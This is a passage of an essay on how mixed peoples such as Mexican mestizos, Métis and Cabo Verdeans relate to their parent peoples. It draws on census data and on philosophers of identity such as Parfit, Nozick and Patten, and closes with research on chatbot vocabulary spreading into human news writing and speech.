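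### Bonfil Batalla and the civilization under the label

By the 1970s, Mexican anthropologists were attacking this programme, and Guillermo Bonfil Batalla made the best-known argument against it in *México profundo* ("Deep Mexico", 1987). He held that Mesoamerican civilization, the common culture of the region's settled farming peoples before the Spanish came, survived in Indigenous communities and among millions of people who called themselves mestizos. They grew maize, beans and squash together in the same field, treated illness as their ancestors had, and owed one another unpaid work for the village. He contrasted this Mexico with an "imaginary" one, the Western country its elites had been trying to build.

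Bonfil distinguished mixture from what he called de-Indianization, in which people give up their identity under pressure. A village could stop calling itself Indian in one generation, perhaps because the name brought contempt, without changing much about how it farmed, ate or worshipped. This could happen without any biological mixture. In his view, many mestizos were therefore Indigenous people whom the state had persuaded to use another name.

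Bonfil's distinction seems right, and Barth had already separated the history of a group from the history of its culture. But it limits what Bonfil can claim. If the people of a formerly Nahua village no longer regard themselves as Nahua, the Nahua have lost a community, even if a civilization that many peoples shared continues there. His evidence is also open to the objection that Frazier and Herskovits faced, since village customs had changed for over four centuries. Villagers ploughed with oxen, which the Spanish had brought, and honoured Catholic saints. Rich families in Mexico City also eat tortillas, a food of Indigenous origin. The anthropologist Claudio Lomnitz objected to dividing the country into a real nation and an imaginary one, because the people in each had shaped the other.

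### How many Indigenous and Afro-Mexican people there are now

Mexicans who identify as Indigenous now far outnumber those who speak an Indigenous language. In 2000, census takers asked people whether they belonged to a named group such as the Nahua or the Maya, and in 2010 whether they considered themselves Indigenous according to their culture. The table's figures for 2000 and 2010 come from Saldívar and Walsh, and the rest from Mexico's statistics institute, INEGI. The percentages are not strictly comparable because some cover everyone and others leave out young children.

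| Year | Identify as Indigenous | Speak an Indigenous language |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| 2010 | 14.9% | 6.6% |
| 2020 | 19.4% | 6.1% |
| 2023 (survey) | about 30% | about 6% |
| 2025 (survey) | 18.6% | 5.9% |

The newest figures come from a survey of 7.3 million homes in late 2025. Crónica's *Con 130.9 millones de habitantes, México alcanza lugar número 11* (2026) reports that 24.2 million people considered themselves Indigenous and 7.4 million spoke an Indigenous language. It also reports that 2.1 million people, or 1.6 per cent, considered themselves Afro-Mexican or of African descent, down from about 2 per cent in 2020, when a full census first included the question.

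INEGI's *Estadísticas a propósito del Día Internacional de los Pueblos Indígenas* (2025) gives a much higher total from the 2023 survey, 39.2 million people, of whom only 7 million spoke an Indigenous language. Births and deaths cannot account for a fall of 15 million in two years, so differences in the questions or the sampling are probably responsible. For the same reason, the rise since 2000 is not good evidence of population growth. The rise does count against the idea that absorption is always final, since many people whom officials would have counted as mestizos now call themselves Indigenous when asked. It is harder to tell whether they live in an Indigenous community or only remember one.

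The number of speakers is steadier. There are far more of them than in 1895, though officials did not count bilingual people that year. Their share of the population has shrunk. It will probably keep shrinking, because the 2023 survey found that speakers are older on average than other Mexicans.

### Whitening in Brazil

Some Brazilian thinkers expected mixture to remove one parent people and leave the other in place. Slave ships had brought nearly five million Africans to Brazil, far more than to the United States, and slavery lasted in Brazil until 1888. Many European scientists claimed that a country with so many Black and mixed people could not progress. Members of the Brazilian elite replied that mixture would make the population white.

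João Batista de Lacerda, director of the National Museum in Rio de Janeiro, presented this theory at a congress on race in London in 1911. He believed that mixed people preferred lighter partners, that European immigrants would supply many of these partners, and that Black Brazilians, whom abolition had left poor and without support, would die out. He expected both Black and mixed Brazilians to disappear within about a century. He illustrated the idea with Modesto Brocos's painting *The Redemption of Ham* (1895), in which a dark-skinned grandmother raises her hands in thanks beside her lighter daughter, a white son-in-law and a pale baby.

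Brazilian government policy supported the theory. An 1890 decree admitted healthy workers freely but required those from Africa or Asia to get permission from Congress, and the state of São Paulo paid the fares of many Italians. The white share of the population rose from 44 per cent in 1890 to about 63 per cent in 1940. Part of the rise came from immigration, and part probably came from officials recording people of some African descent as white. But the trend reversed, and in 2022 Brazilians who described themselves as *pardo*, or brown, were the largest group at 45.3 per cent, followed by white people at 43.5 per cent and Black people at 10.2 per cent.

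Lacerda's forecast depended on how people classified children at least as much as on whom they married. If a light-skinned child of a mixed couple counts as white, African ancestry can spread through the population while the number of people counted as Black falls. White Americans at the time applied the opposite rule and would have called the baby in Brocos's painting Black.

The sociologist Gilberto Freyre changed the tone of the debate with *Casa-Grande & Senzala* (1933), which praised African contributions to Brazilian life and treated mixture as valuable in itself, not as a route to whiteness. Later writers called his picture "racial democracy". Abdias do Nascimento, a Black playwright and politician, responded in 1978 that Brazil had celebrated mixture to hide the destruction of its Black population, which he called genocide. The word fits what Lacerda hoped for better than it fits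 ordinary intermarriage, but Nascimento was right that praise for mixture did not protect Black Brazilians from discrimination.

### The case for mestizaje and its critics

Mestizaje also has a serious defence. In the 1920s, educated people in much of the world believed that races should stay apart and that mixed people were inferior. A government that told its citizens they were all mixed, and better for it, gave poor people with brown skin a central place in the nation. Nobody had to prove pure descent to belong. Many families already had mixed ancestry, so the idea described their lives better than the old colonial categories had. Saldívar and Walsh criticize the policy but agree that it had a progressive side as a reply to white supremacy in Europe and the United States.

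Critics point out that Indigenous people could join the nation as equals only once they spoke Spanish and lived like other Mexicans, so those who wanted to remain Indigenous had to wait for equality. INEGI found that people who both speak an Indigenous language and identify as Indigenous averaged 6.5 years of schooling in 2023, against 10.6 for other Mexicans. The Zapatista rebels who rose in the southern state of Chiapas in 1994 demanded self-government for Indigenous communities, which was hard to reconcile with the ideal of a single mixed people.

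Gloria Anzaldúa, a Chicana (Mexican American) writer from south Texas, tried to keep the ideal of mixture without the demand for uniformity. In *Borderlands/La Frontera* (1987), she began her chapter on the "new mestiza" with Vasconcelos's cosmic race. Her mestiza grows up among Mexican, Indigenous and Anglo-American cultures that contradict one another, and faces contempt as a woman and, in Anzaldúa's own case, as a lesbian. She learns to tolerate the contradictions without choosing a side. The book switches between English and Spanish, with some Nahuatl, often without translation.

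Anzaldúa described being a mestiza as a way of thinking that a person can adopt, so her version puts no pressure on parent peoples such as the Nahua to dissolve. María Josefina Saldaña-Portillo, a scholar of Latino literature, has argued that Chicano writers, including Anzaldúa, draw on Aztec goddesses and a lost Indigenous past while paying little attention to living Indigenous people, whose claims to land and government are quite different. This criticism seems fair to parts of her book, but it applies less to Anzaldúa than to governments that filled museums with Aztec sculpture while teachers punished children for speaking Nahuatl.

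### Numbers, power and separate communities

Suppose that half a population belongs to people A and half to people B, that all couples have the same number of children, and that everyone chooses a partner at random. The same marriages can then produce different outcomes after three generations, depending on how the society classifies the children of mixed couples.

| Classification of a mixed couple's child | People A | People B | New people |
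|---|---|---|---|
| As B | 0.4% | 99.6% | none |
| As A | 99.6% | 0.4% | none |
| As a member of a new people | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

In the first row, only children with two A parents count as A, so A's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. In the last row, anyone with a parent from the new people belongs to it. In every row, half the population's ancestry still comes from A, so researchers could not use DNA to tell these outcomes apart.

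Both parent peoples soon dwindle to almost nothing if people choose partners at random and all mixed children join the new people. A parent people lasts only if enough of its members have children together. If nine in ten of its members married within the group and no mixed children counted as members, its share of the population would shrink by a tenth each generation, a loss that slightly larger families could offset.

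Group size therefore matters mainly because members of a small group have few partners to choose from within it. It did not determine which language became dominant in Mexico, where the Spanish were always a small minority. Power mattered more, because those who held it decided how to classify children, which language courts and schools used, and who could hold land. The Mexican census rule of 1895 worked like the first row of the table, except that officials applied it to languages instead of parents. Holding power does not always preserve a conqueror's culture, however. The Franks ruled northern France and still lost their language.

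The history of Mexico's Black population suggests that having a separate community matters most to whether a people survives mixing. In the mid-seventeenth century, people of African descent far outnumbered European-born Spaniards. But they mostly lived among other people in towns, on estates and near mines, and few had villages or lands of their own. Indigenous communities had both, and officials whom Spain recognised. Although epidemics had killed most of the Indigenous population, dozens of Indigenous peoples still exist under their own names, while most descendants of the Africans became mestizos. The Afro-Mexicans who remained most distinct include those of the Costa Chica, a stretch of the Pacific coast where they had formed villages.

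A similar pattern appears across Mexico's states today. In the southern state of Oaxaca, where many villages still own land in common and choose their officials by local custom, 26.3 per cent of people both speak an Indigenous language and identify as Indigenous, according to INEGI. In Aguascalientes, in the centre-north, the figure is 0.04 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the effect of land and self-government, because the region around Aguascalientes had fewer settled farming villages even before the Spanish came.

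## Can a new people continue two older peoples at once?

When a Nahua village in central Mexico became mestizo, its people often had both Nahua and Spanish ancestors, spoke Spanish, and still farmed much as their grandparents had. They seem to have carried on something from both peoples. But people who ask whether a group has survived often want to know whether it is still the same group, which requires more than carrying something on.

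Philosophers call this stricter relation identity over time. An old man is identical with the boy he once was, even if nobody would recognise him from a photograph of the boy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) begins with a puzzle about change. If a thing has changed, it seems that the thing before and the thing after cannot be the same, but if they are not the same, then no single thing has changed. Aristotle's solution was to distinguish accidental changes, such as painting a house, from essential ones, which end the thing's existence. A people can likewise change its language, food and territory and remain the same people. Merging creates a separate difficulty, which would remain even if nobody gave up any customs.

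### Why one people cannot be identical with two

Suppose that two peoples, A and B, merge into a new people, N. Before the merger A and B were distinct, so they could trade with each other, go to war, and make treaties that did not bind the other. Now suppose that N is the same people as A, only later, and also the same people as B. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so if N is A and N is B, then A is B. But A and B were two peoples, so N cannot be identical with both. The Métis, for example, cannot be the same people as both the Cree and the French, because the Cree and the French of 1700 were different peoples.

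The new people, N, could still be identical with one of the two older peoples. The Yao took in outsiders for generations and remained Yao, and nobody thinks they became the same people as the families they adopted from. Their continuity is plausible because they kept their name, rites and rules of membership. Where the two sides contributed more equally, there is no good reason to pick one, so the remaining option is that N is identical with neither. Although this sounds like replacement, it would be strange to conclude that the two peoples disappeared without heirs, because N is heir to both.

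### Parfit on division and fusion

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought it was a mistake to treat identity as what matters. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) discusses an imaginary operation that the philosopher David Wiggins had described. A surgeon divides a man's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so the man would presumably have survived if the surgeon had transplanted one half and thrown the other away.

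It is hard to see how the man could fail to survive the double operation, since, as Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He could not survive as only one of the two people, because they are exactly alike and nothing could make him one and not the other. It is also hard to see how he could be both, because they could live at opposite ends of the earth and not recognise each other if they met. If one killed the other in a duel, nobody could say whether it was murder or suicide.

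Parfit concluded that the man survives as two people without being identical to either. His relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and the only difference is that it holds twice. Parfit thought that anyone who regarded this as death would "confuse nought with two".

Two people might also fuse. Their bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up who seems to remember both lives. In Parfit's example, one of the original two likes the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The resulting person can have both tastes and make both trips. But if one hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the resulting person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

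Parfit admitted that regarding fusion as death is less absurd than regarding division as death, because the person who results from fusion is not wholly like either original. He still thought it was a mistake, since many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics, and someone about to fuse could choose a partner as carefully as people choose a spouse. He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival must come in degrees.

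When peoples merge, some of their inheritances are also compatible and others are not. The founders of Michif could combine French nouns with Cree verbs. But a child cannot belong only to its mother's clan and also only to its father's family, so parents from peoples with these two rules have to choose one or make a new one. Peoples often make a new one, a possibility that Parfit's example leaves out. On the plantation that Mintz and Price imagined, some people honoured twins and others feared them, and they developed a new ritual, whereas Parfit's two voters ended up with no fixed opinion.

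David Lewis, an American philosopher, tried to keep identity as what matters. He held that two people had existed before the division and had shared one body until then, as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replied that Lewis could not keep identity as what matters in this way. Applied in reverse to peoples, Lewis's idea would make the Métis a stretch that the Cree and the French share. This would be consistent, but the Métis would have no existence of their own. Ontario argued similarly in *Powley*, trying to derive all Métis rights from Indian ancestors, and the judges rejected the argument.

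### How far back the connections go

Parfit distinguished connectedness from continuity, two relations that people tend to confuse. Someone is connected to an earlier person by direct links, such as remembering what that person did or carrying out what that person intended. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being five. Connectedness fades with time even when continuity remains, and Parfit thought connectedness mattered more.

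Derek Parfit imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. After enough years, everyone alive at the earlier date might be an ancestor of everyone alive at the later one, and the word "ancestral" would be too broad to be useful. Over the long run, human peoples have merged and split in a somewhat similar way. If any unbroken chain were enough for continuity, most peoples would continue most of the older peoples of their region, and calling one people a continuation of another would be nearly uninformative. Asking how many direct links remain is more informative.

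Parfit used nations as an easy case to persuade readers of his view about persons. He thought nobody would insist that "Was England the same nation after 1066?" must have an answer. In a later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity*, he explained that a nation's existence just consists in a group of people living together in certain ways on some territory. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learns that such a group is called a copse, has learned something about English and nothing about the trees. Similarly, a historian who knew who held the land after the Norman Conquest, what language they spoke and whom they married would discover nothing more by asking whether England was the same nation.

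This seems right about the facts, but unlike trees in a copse, members of a people act on what they believe about their past, and judges and ministers act on such beliefs too. If a court decides that a community continues an older one, its members may be able to hunt for food without a licence. Parfit could accept this, since these are also facts about what people say and do. But the choice of description still affects what happens next, even if it adds no fact about what has already happened.

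### Nozick's closest continuer

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's closest continuer and is close enough to it. The closest continuer is the thing that grew out of the earlier one and is closer to it than anything else that did. If two candidates tie for closest, neither is the original.

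Nozick's own example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. He imagined that three of its twenty members reached Istanbul and kept meeting there, and that in 1943 they heard that all the others were dead. The three would then be the Vienna Circle. But if they learned in 1945 that nine others had reached America and continued the same discussions, the American group would turn out to be the Circle, and the Istanbul group an offshoot.

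So whether the group in Istanbul is the Vienna Circle depends on people an ocean away whom its members may know nothing about. Many philosophers find that kind of dependence harder to accept about persons than about peoples. If disease had killed everyone else who called themselves Cree by 1850, the Métis families who spoke Cree and lived by the hunt might reasonably have counted as what remained of the Cree people. Nobody needed to consider whether they did, because there were many Cree bands with their own chiefs.

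Nozick's rule does not let a merged people be identical with both parents either. If neither A nor B had another continuer, N would be the closest continuer of each, and the contradiction would return. Avoiding it requires adding that a parent is identical with N only if it is also N's closest predecessor. N is then identical with the parent it is closer to, or with neither if they tie.

Closeness is difficult to measure. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, describes the rule as a schema that needs weights for the different dimensions, and Nozick admitted that his theory did not supply them. For a ship, material and structure arguably count equally. If sailors replace a ship's planks one by one and somebody builds a second ship from the old planks, equal weights do not settle which ship is the original. Peoples have more dimensions than ships. The Garifuna are closer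 to the peoples of West and Central Africa in ancestry, but closer to the Caribs in language and name. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, adds that Nozick ruled out division for persons but allowed it for human beings, so even the rule about branching depends on the kind of thing in question.

### Patten's account of cultures

In *Rethinking Culture* (2011), Alan Patten, a political theorist at Princeton, used Parfit's distinction to explain how a culture can last. He begins with the cultures of France and French Canada in 1800, which were both plausibly continuations of the French culture of 1600. But they were clearly two cultures, and if both had been identical with the culture of 1600, they would have been identical with each other. So one culture can continue another without being the same culture.

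This leaves the question of what it means to continue. Patten could not define a culture by a set of beliefs or customs, because the members of any large group disagree about both, and both change. He considered an idea he drew from the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, that a culture continues when its own members choose the changes and is lost when outsiders impose them. He rejected it because of a story the biologist John Terborgh told about Misael, a Machiguenga man from the Peruvian Amazon.

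Misael was famous in his Machiguenga village for his skill with the bow and arrow. He moved his family to Boca Manu, a river port where people of many origins lived, because it had a better school. His skill was worth little there, and he took menial work and put up with being treated as a second-class citizen. His children would grow up speaking Spanish with teachers, classmates and eventually employers who were not Machiguenga. If enough families chose to do the same, Machiguenga culture would disappear.

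Patten concluded that a culture's continuity depends on who controls socialization, meaning all the processes that shape people's beliefs and values, including family, school, work, government, the media and language. If existing members of a culture control the socialization of newcomers, whether children or immigrants, then "to that extent" the newcomers' culture continues theirs. If others take that control or members give it up, and no group is left whose socialization they control, their culture is lost.

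Quebec shows how a culture can change without being lost. During the Quiet Revolution of the mid-twentieth century, French-speaking Quebecers changed many of their values and institutions within a generation. But French-speaking Quebecers had raised the people who made these changes, and those people raised the next generation, so on Patten's account the culture continued. Some governments took children from their families and put them in residential schools, which Patten calls an especially brutal way to extinguish a culture. The Mexican boarding school of the 1920s had a similar purpose but used a gentler method.

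Patten's account does not depend on ancestry. In Iceland, the original settlers' culture has mostly passed to their own descendants, but he thinks that elsewhere a family's descendants can become full members of a culture that other people's ancestors established. He also separates culture from identity, meaning what people call themselves. People can grow up in a culture and feel nothing for it, or feel strongly about an ancestral group whose way of life they barely share. So of the four things a parent people can pass on, his test covers language and upbringing, but not ancestry or a name with political standing.

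### What the test implies about mixture

Patten's two articles on this account never work through a case in which two cultures merge, so applying his definitions to such a case requires an inference, though a fairly direct one.

By his definition, members of a culture control an institution if they hold most of its positions of power, or if most of the other participants have already had some upbringing in that culture elsewhere. For schools, he counts pupils who have "one or both" parents in the culture. Members of both cultures would therefore control a Red River schoolroom full of children with Cree mothers and French fathers. The same applies to the household, where neither parent had sole control. Since he treats continuity as a matter of degree, the children's culture partly continued both their mothers' culture and their fathers'.

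Métis culture could also be a new culture. Patten (2013), in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*, writes that a new culture emerges when strong formative influences begin to affect a group but not people outside it. The buffalo hunt, with its captains and laws, was such an influence. The Métis could then have a culture of their own that continued two others. In the case of France, by contrast, one culture had two continuations.

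Does continuation then come in degrees? It seems to. Suppose that Cree relatives control half the upbringing of the founding generation and French relatives the other half. If the new people afterwards raises all its own children, each founding half passes down the chain undiminished. But suppose that an outside government's schools take over a fifth of the upbringing of every later generation. After *n* generations, the share that traces back to the Cree founders is

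0.5 × 0.8^*n*

which is about 16 per cent after five generations. Another 16 per cent traces back to the French, and about two-thirds to the government's schools.

The earlier calculation for ancestry fits culture less well. Children get half of their DNA from each parent, so more ancestry from one people means less from the other, but learning one culture doesn't have to mean learning less of another. The founders of Michif, for example, spoke both French and Cree fluently. A generation could therefore continue two cultures very fully, at least until its members had to choose what to teach their own children. No one has a way to measure how much of each culture a people continues, so judgements can't be much more precise than "mostly", "partly" or "barely".

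Control is also easy to misjudge where some people own others. The Portuguese governed Cabo Verde, ran its churches and held many of the children's mothers in slavery, so by the rule about positions of power they controlled the children's upbringing. But most of the people the children lived among were African or of African descent, so by the rule about participants the Africans controlled it too. The test seems to give the right result here, that Cabo Verdean culture continued both, but it does not account for the Portuguese having taken their share of control by force.

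### Booth's objections

The political theorist William James Booth argued in *Maîtres Chez Nous* (French for "masters in our own house") (2013) that the whole account failed. He held that it was no real alternative to defining cultures by their essential features, did not meet liberal standards, and could not support the claims of conquered communities.

Booth's conceptual objection was that the test is circular. To tell whether members of a culture control the upbringing of the young, one must already know who its members are. Booth pointed out that a bar mitzvah or a Catholic confirmation brings children into a tradition that people already regard as theirs. Patten answered that such beliefs help cause a culture's continuity but do not define it. A Somali family that moves to the United States, sends its children to public school and watches American television is becoming American, though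 nobody thought of the family as American beforehand.

That reply seems adequate for the Somali family, because nobody doubts who the Americans are, but it is less adequate for mixed families. When a Métis grandmother taught her grandchildren Cree songs in 1850, she might have been passing on Cree culture, Métis culture or both. To decide, we need to know which culture she belonged to, and that depends on who brought her up. This reasoning is not viciously circular, because we can trace her upbringing back to ancestors whose membership nobody disputes, but the answer for her own generation remains unclear.

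Booth also doubted that control could explain why continuity is valuable, since an authoritarian elite might control how children grow up. Patten replied that his account defines continuity, and that whether continuity deserves protection also depends on other principles. He added that people raised in an illiberal culture can still have good reasons to value its language, food and everyday customs. This distinction is helpful for creole societies because one can say that a slaveholding people's culture continued in its victims' descendants without saying that this was good.

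Booth's last objection concerned conquest. He argued that when Britain defeated the French at Quebec in 1759, the settlers lost control over how their society reproduced itself, so by this test their culture should have disappeared. Patten thought this exaggerated the importance of the state. The British had a limited effect on French Canadians' families, churches, language and villages, and made no wholehearted attempt to turn them into English speakers. He agreed that conquerors sometimes do make such an attempt. His reply also fits Mexico's Indigenous peoples, whose villages kept much of their own life under Spanish rule.

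### Phillips's worry about control

In *What makes culture special?*, the British political theorist Anne Phillips (2017) responds to *Equal Recognition*, a 2014 book in which Patten developed his account into an argument for minority rights. She accepts that cultures are passed on through power, but this troubles her. She finds it odd that a group's past ability to control its young should help qualify it for special treatment.

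Phillips compares Misael with a miner's son who goes to university and can no longer talk easily to his parents. The parents have also lost the chance to pass on their way of thinking to their grandchildren, but few people would ask the state to halt the decline of mining culture. Most liberals also wouldn't want to restore arranged marriage for immigrant parents whose children have picked up other ideas at school. Phillips thinks Misael's case is different because of the history of dispossession and discrimination behind it, and because that history still shows in present inequalities.

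She criticizes the claim to rights, so one could agree with her and still use control to decide whether one culture continues another. But her argument also points to a weakness in that use, because peoples differ in how much control others allowed them. Africans in colonial Mexico, who mostly had no villages of their own, therefore do poorly on a test based on control. That result may be accurate, but it does not show that they cared less than the Nahua did about what they lost.

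### Recent work on social groups

Philosophers have recently written more about what social groups are than about what happens when they merge. Katherine Ritchie, in "Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups" (2020), explains groups through networks of social relations. On a view of this kind, a court can outlast all its judges because other people come to fill the same positions, and a people outlives its members in much the same way. But when two peoples merge, the network itself changes, as it does when a clan system meets a different rule of inheritance, so philosophers still need to explain how much of it must remain for the older peoples to continue.

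Brian Epstein argues in "What Are Social Groups?" (2019) that groups are too varied for a single theory, and that philosophers should work out the nature of each kind separately. If he is right, a rule that suits courts or football clubs may not suit peoples. A club's constitution can state what happens in a merger, but a people rarely has one, and its members may disagree about the result for centuries.

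### The cases compared

Much of the disagreement about mixed peoples comes from confusing whether the new people continues a parent people with whether that parent also lives on elsewhere as a people of its own. The answers in the table are judgements based mainly on who raised the early generations. The last row, on the French, is for comparison.

| New people | Parent | Does the new people continue this parent? | Does the parent live on elsewhere? |
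|---|---|---|---|
| Métis | Cree and Ojibwe | Partly, through mothers and their relatives | Yes, with their own chiefs and treaties |
| Métis | French and Scots | Partly, through fathers, churches and employers | Yes, in Quebec, France and Scotland |
| Cabo Verdeans | Portuguese | Partly, through government, church and most of the words of Kriolu | Yes, in Portugal |
| Cabo Verdeans | Wolof, Mandinka, Temne and others | Partly, through mothers and neighbours, but no one people's customs survived whole | Yes, on the African mainland |
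| Seminole | Creeks | Largely, through clans, languages and towns | Yes, mostly in Oklahoma |
| Seminole | Apalachee and other mission peoples | Unproven, and slightly at most | Hardly, though a small Louisiana community claims Apalachee descent |
| Mexican mestizos | Spanish | Largely, through language, law and religion | Yes, in Spain |
| Mexican mestizos | Nahua, Zapotec and others | Largely in some villages, barely in some cities | Yes, in their own communities |
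| Mexican mestizos | Africans | Barely, except by ancestry | Yes, in Africa |
| French | Gallo-Romans | Largely, through language | No |

The Seminole come closest to simply continuing an older people, because Creek migrants raised most of the early generations by Creek rules. They could count as a division of the Creeks, much as French Canada was a division of France. Some people who had escaped slavery joined Seminole families, but most of their descendants belong to a separate people, the Seminole Maroons, so the table has no row for them.

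It is hardest to judge whether the Cabo Verdeans continue their African parent peoples. Captives came from several peoples and their children grew up speaking Kriolu, so a Wolof mother could rarely have given her children a Wolof upbringing. But the link between African ancestry and African expressions suggests that families did hand something on. It is fair to say that the Cabo Verdeans partly continue West Africa as a whole, though probably too generous to say so of any one people there.

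In most rows, the parent people still exists elsewhere, and the new people replaced it only in particular places, if at all, so the Métis can be heirs of the Cree without being their rivals. The Gallo-Romans, by contrast, passed on their language to the French, but nobody is a Gallo-Roman today. A new people can therefore both continue a parent and end it as a distinct people, because continuing a people doesn't mean being the same people.

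A Nahua village that became mestizo continued much of Nahua life but was no longer a Nahua community, while the Nahua elsewhere remained a people. Of the cases here, the Apalachee and the other mission peoples come closest to being replaced outright, though English attacks, not mixing, destroyed their communities.

### Whether it is a loss

If the Gallo-Romans live on in the French, perhaps nobody lost anything. Parfit's remarks on fusion lend this some support, since he thought only very self-satisfied people would regard a change in some of their characteristics as death. But the two people in his example could choose each other, and he even imagined a "trial fusion" to check that they were compatible. Enslaved women in Cabo Verde had no such trial and often no choice. Mixing can also be one-sided. In Parfit's example, both people give up their political party when they fuse, whereas in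 Mexico's rural schools the Indigenous pupils had to give up their language.

Patten gives two kinds of reasons why people care about a culture's survival, and both apply to a merger. The first is what the culture enables people to do. Misael values particular rituals and skills that he is more likely to find among Machiguenga than in Boca Manu, where he may also face discrimination or lack the Spanish he needs to do well. The second is attachment to the culture that formed them, which people often value for its own sake. These losses fall mainly on those who live through the change. Once a merger is complete, their great-grandchildren speak the common language, belong to the majority, and are unlikely to miss customs they never knew.

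The loss may still have been real, just as a death is still a loss after the last mourner dies. But it may not have been an injustice. In *Equal Recognition*, a reply to critics of his book, Patten (2015) holds that people are owed a fair opportunity to pursue their cultural commitments, not a guarantee that those commitments will succeed. If two peoples intermarry freely and their children prefer a shared way of life, nobody has wronged the older peoples, though some grandparents will grieve. If officials punished children for speaking their language, the descendants inherit a wrong as well as a loss. In that case, Phillips's emphasis on historical injustice seems more useful than any measure of continuity.

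A people that ends by merging into a new one also loses its ability to act collectively. It can no longer make or enforce a treaty, hold land in common or decide who belongs to it. The new people may be able to do these things, but on behalf of all its members, including the descendants of the other parent people. A people's culture may therefore continue in considerable detail when no one is left to press that people's claims.

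Some endings are reversible. Patten notes that people who identify with a culture can revive it by coming under the influence of its remaining members or, if there are none, by learning from its texts and practices. Someone from a mestizo family in Mexico who wants to learn Nahuatl can still find people who grew up speaking it. Timucua, the language of one of the Florida mission peoples, has no native speakers left, so anyone who wanted to bring it back would have to begin with the books that Spanish friars wrote in the seventeenth century.

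## How far have human and AI cultures mixed so far?

Anyone who revived Timucua from the friars' books would have to learn it entirely from writing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn every language that way. Developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. The model's vocabulary and grammar, and the stories and opinions it can reproduce, therefore start out as human.

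Later training changes the proportions. Raters compare the model's answers, and developers adjust it towards the kind the raters prefer. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, measured how far the result differs from human writing. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the first half of each of 100,000 sentences from English news stories of 2020 and 2021 and had it write the rest. In a comparison of twelve words from each ending, the verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings but only 16 of the journalists'.

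*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) raises the possibility that chatbots' word habits reflect the preferences of people other than their users. If so, someone who picks up a word from a chatbot may be borrowing it indirectly from the people who rated its answers.

### Have people picked up chatbots' words?

The change in vocabulary appeared first in scientific papers, where words such as "delve", "underscore" and "intricate" became much more frequent soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Juzek looked for a similar change in about 7 billion words of news writing in 34 languages. For each language, he took the twenty words that the model overused most and compared their frequency in 2020–2021 with 2023–2024. Their frequency rose in 26 languages and fell in 8, with an average rise of 15.1 per cent. For comparison, words that the model and journalists used about equally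 often became 4.5 per cent less frequent.

The overused words often had similar meanings in unrelated languages. In 24 of the 34 languages, they included a verb meaning "emphasize" or "highlight", so chatbots may be pushing many languages in the same direction. But news writing is weak evidence of what people have learned, because a journalist can paste in a chatbot's sentence without adopting its vocabulary. The mix of websites in the collection may also have changed between the two periods, and the comparison words can only partly correct for that.

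Unscripted speech is a better test. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which now covers podcasts up to April 2026, analyses 824,634 English-language episodes, about 737,000 hours of talk. It includes only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and which a program judged spontaneous. The program agreed with human listeners about 90 per cent of the time.

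To find the words that chatbots overuse, researchers had OpenAI's models polish thousands of human texts and recorded which words became more common. They then estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had not been released. For "delve", they combined words that the models did not overuse, weighting them so that their combined frequency closely matched that of "delve" before the release. The combined frequency after the release served as the estimate.

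Between 13 and 18 months after the release, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44 per cent above the estimate (plausible range 22 to 63 per cent). It was about 30 per cent above in education and business podcasts, 9 per cent above in a general sample and slightly below in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the models overused most, 28 became more common in speech, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly.

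Yakura and colleagues tested several rival explanations. More talk about AI explains the rise of "prompt" and "GPU", but not of "boast" and "meticulous", which have nothing to do with the subject. To check whether the words were already rising and ChatGPT merely reflected the trend, they repeated the analysis as if the release had happened at each of 28 earlier dates, and the average change was close to zero. They could not show where each speaker had picked up a word, so some people may have got "delve" from an article or another podcast without ever using a chatbot. *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, which also examined unscripted English speech, leaves open whether such rises reflect the use of a tool or a lasting change in people's own language.

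An experiment with 496 people shows that chatbots can directly influence people's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they described the pictures aloud, they used a given word 61 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17 per cent if it had used the alternative. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, with new pictures and no chatbot, the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. However, people also copy words from human partners, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for months.

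Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the estimate, by 15 per cent in science podcasts and 35 per cent in the general sample. Newer OpenAI models had stopped overusing the word, so people met it less often. That could explain a return to normal, but the fall below normal suggests that some speakers avoided "delve" because it had become known as a chatbot's word. Neighbouring peoples who intermarry sometimes make their speech more distinct in much the same way. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, have stayed more common.

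### Contact between artificial languages

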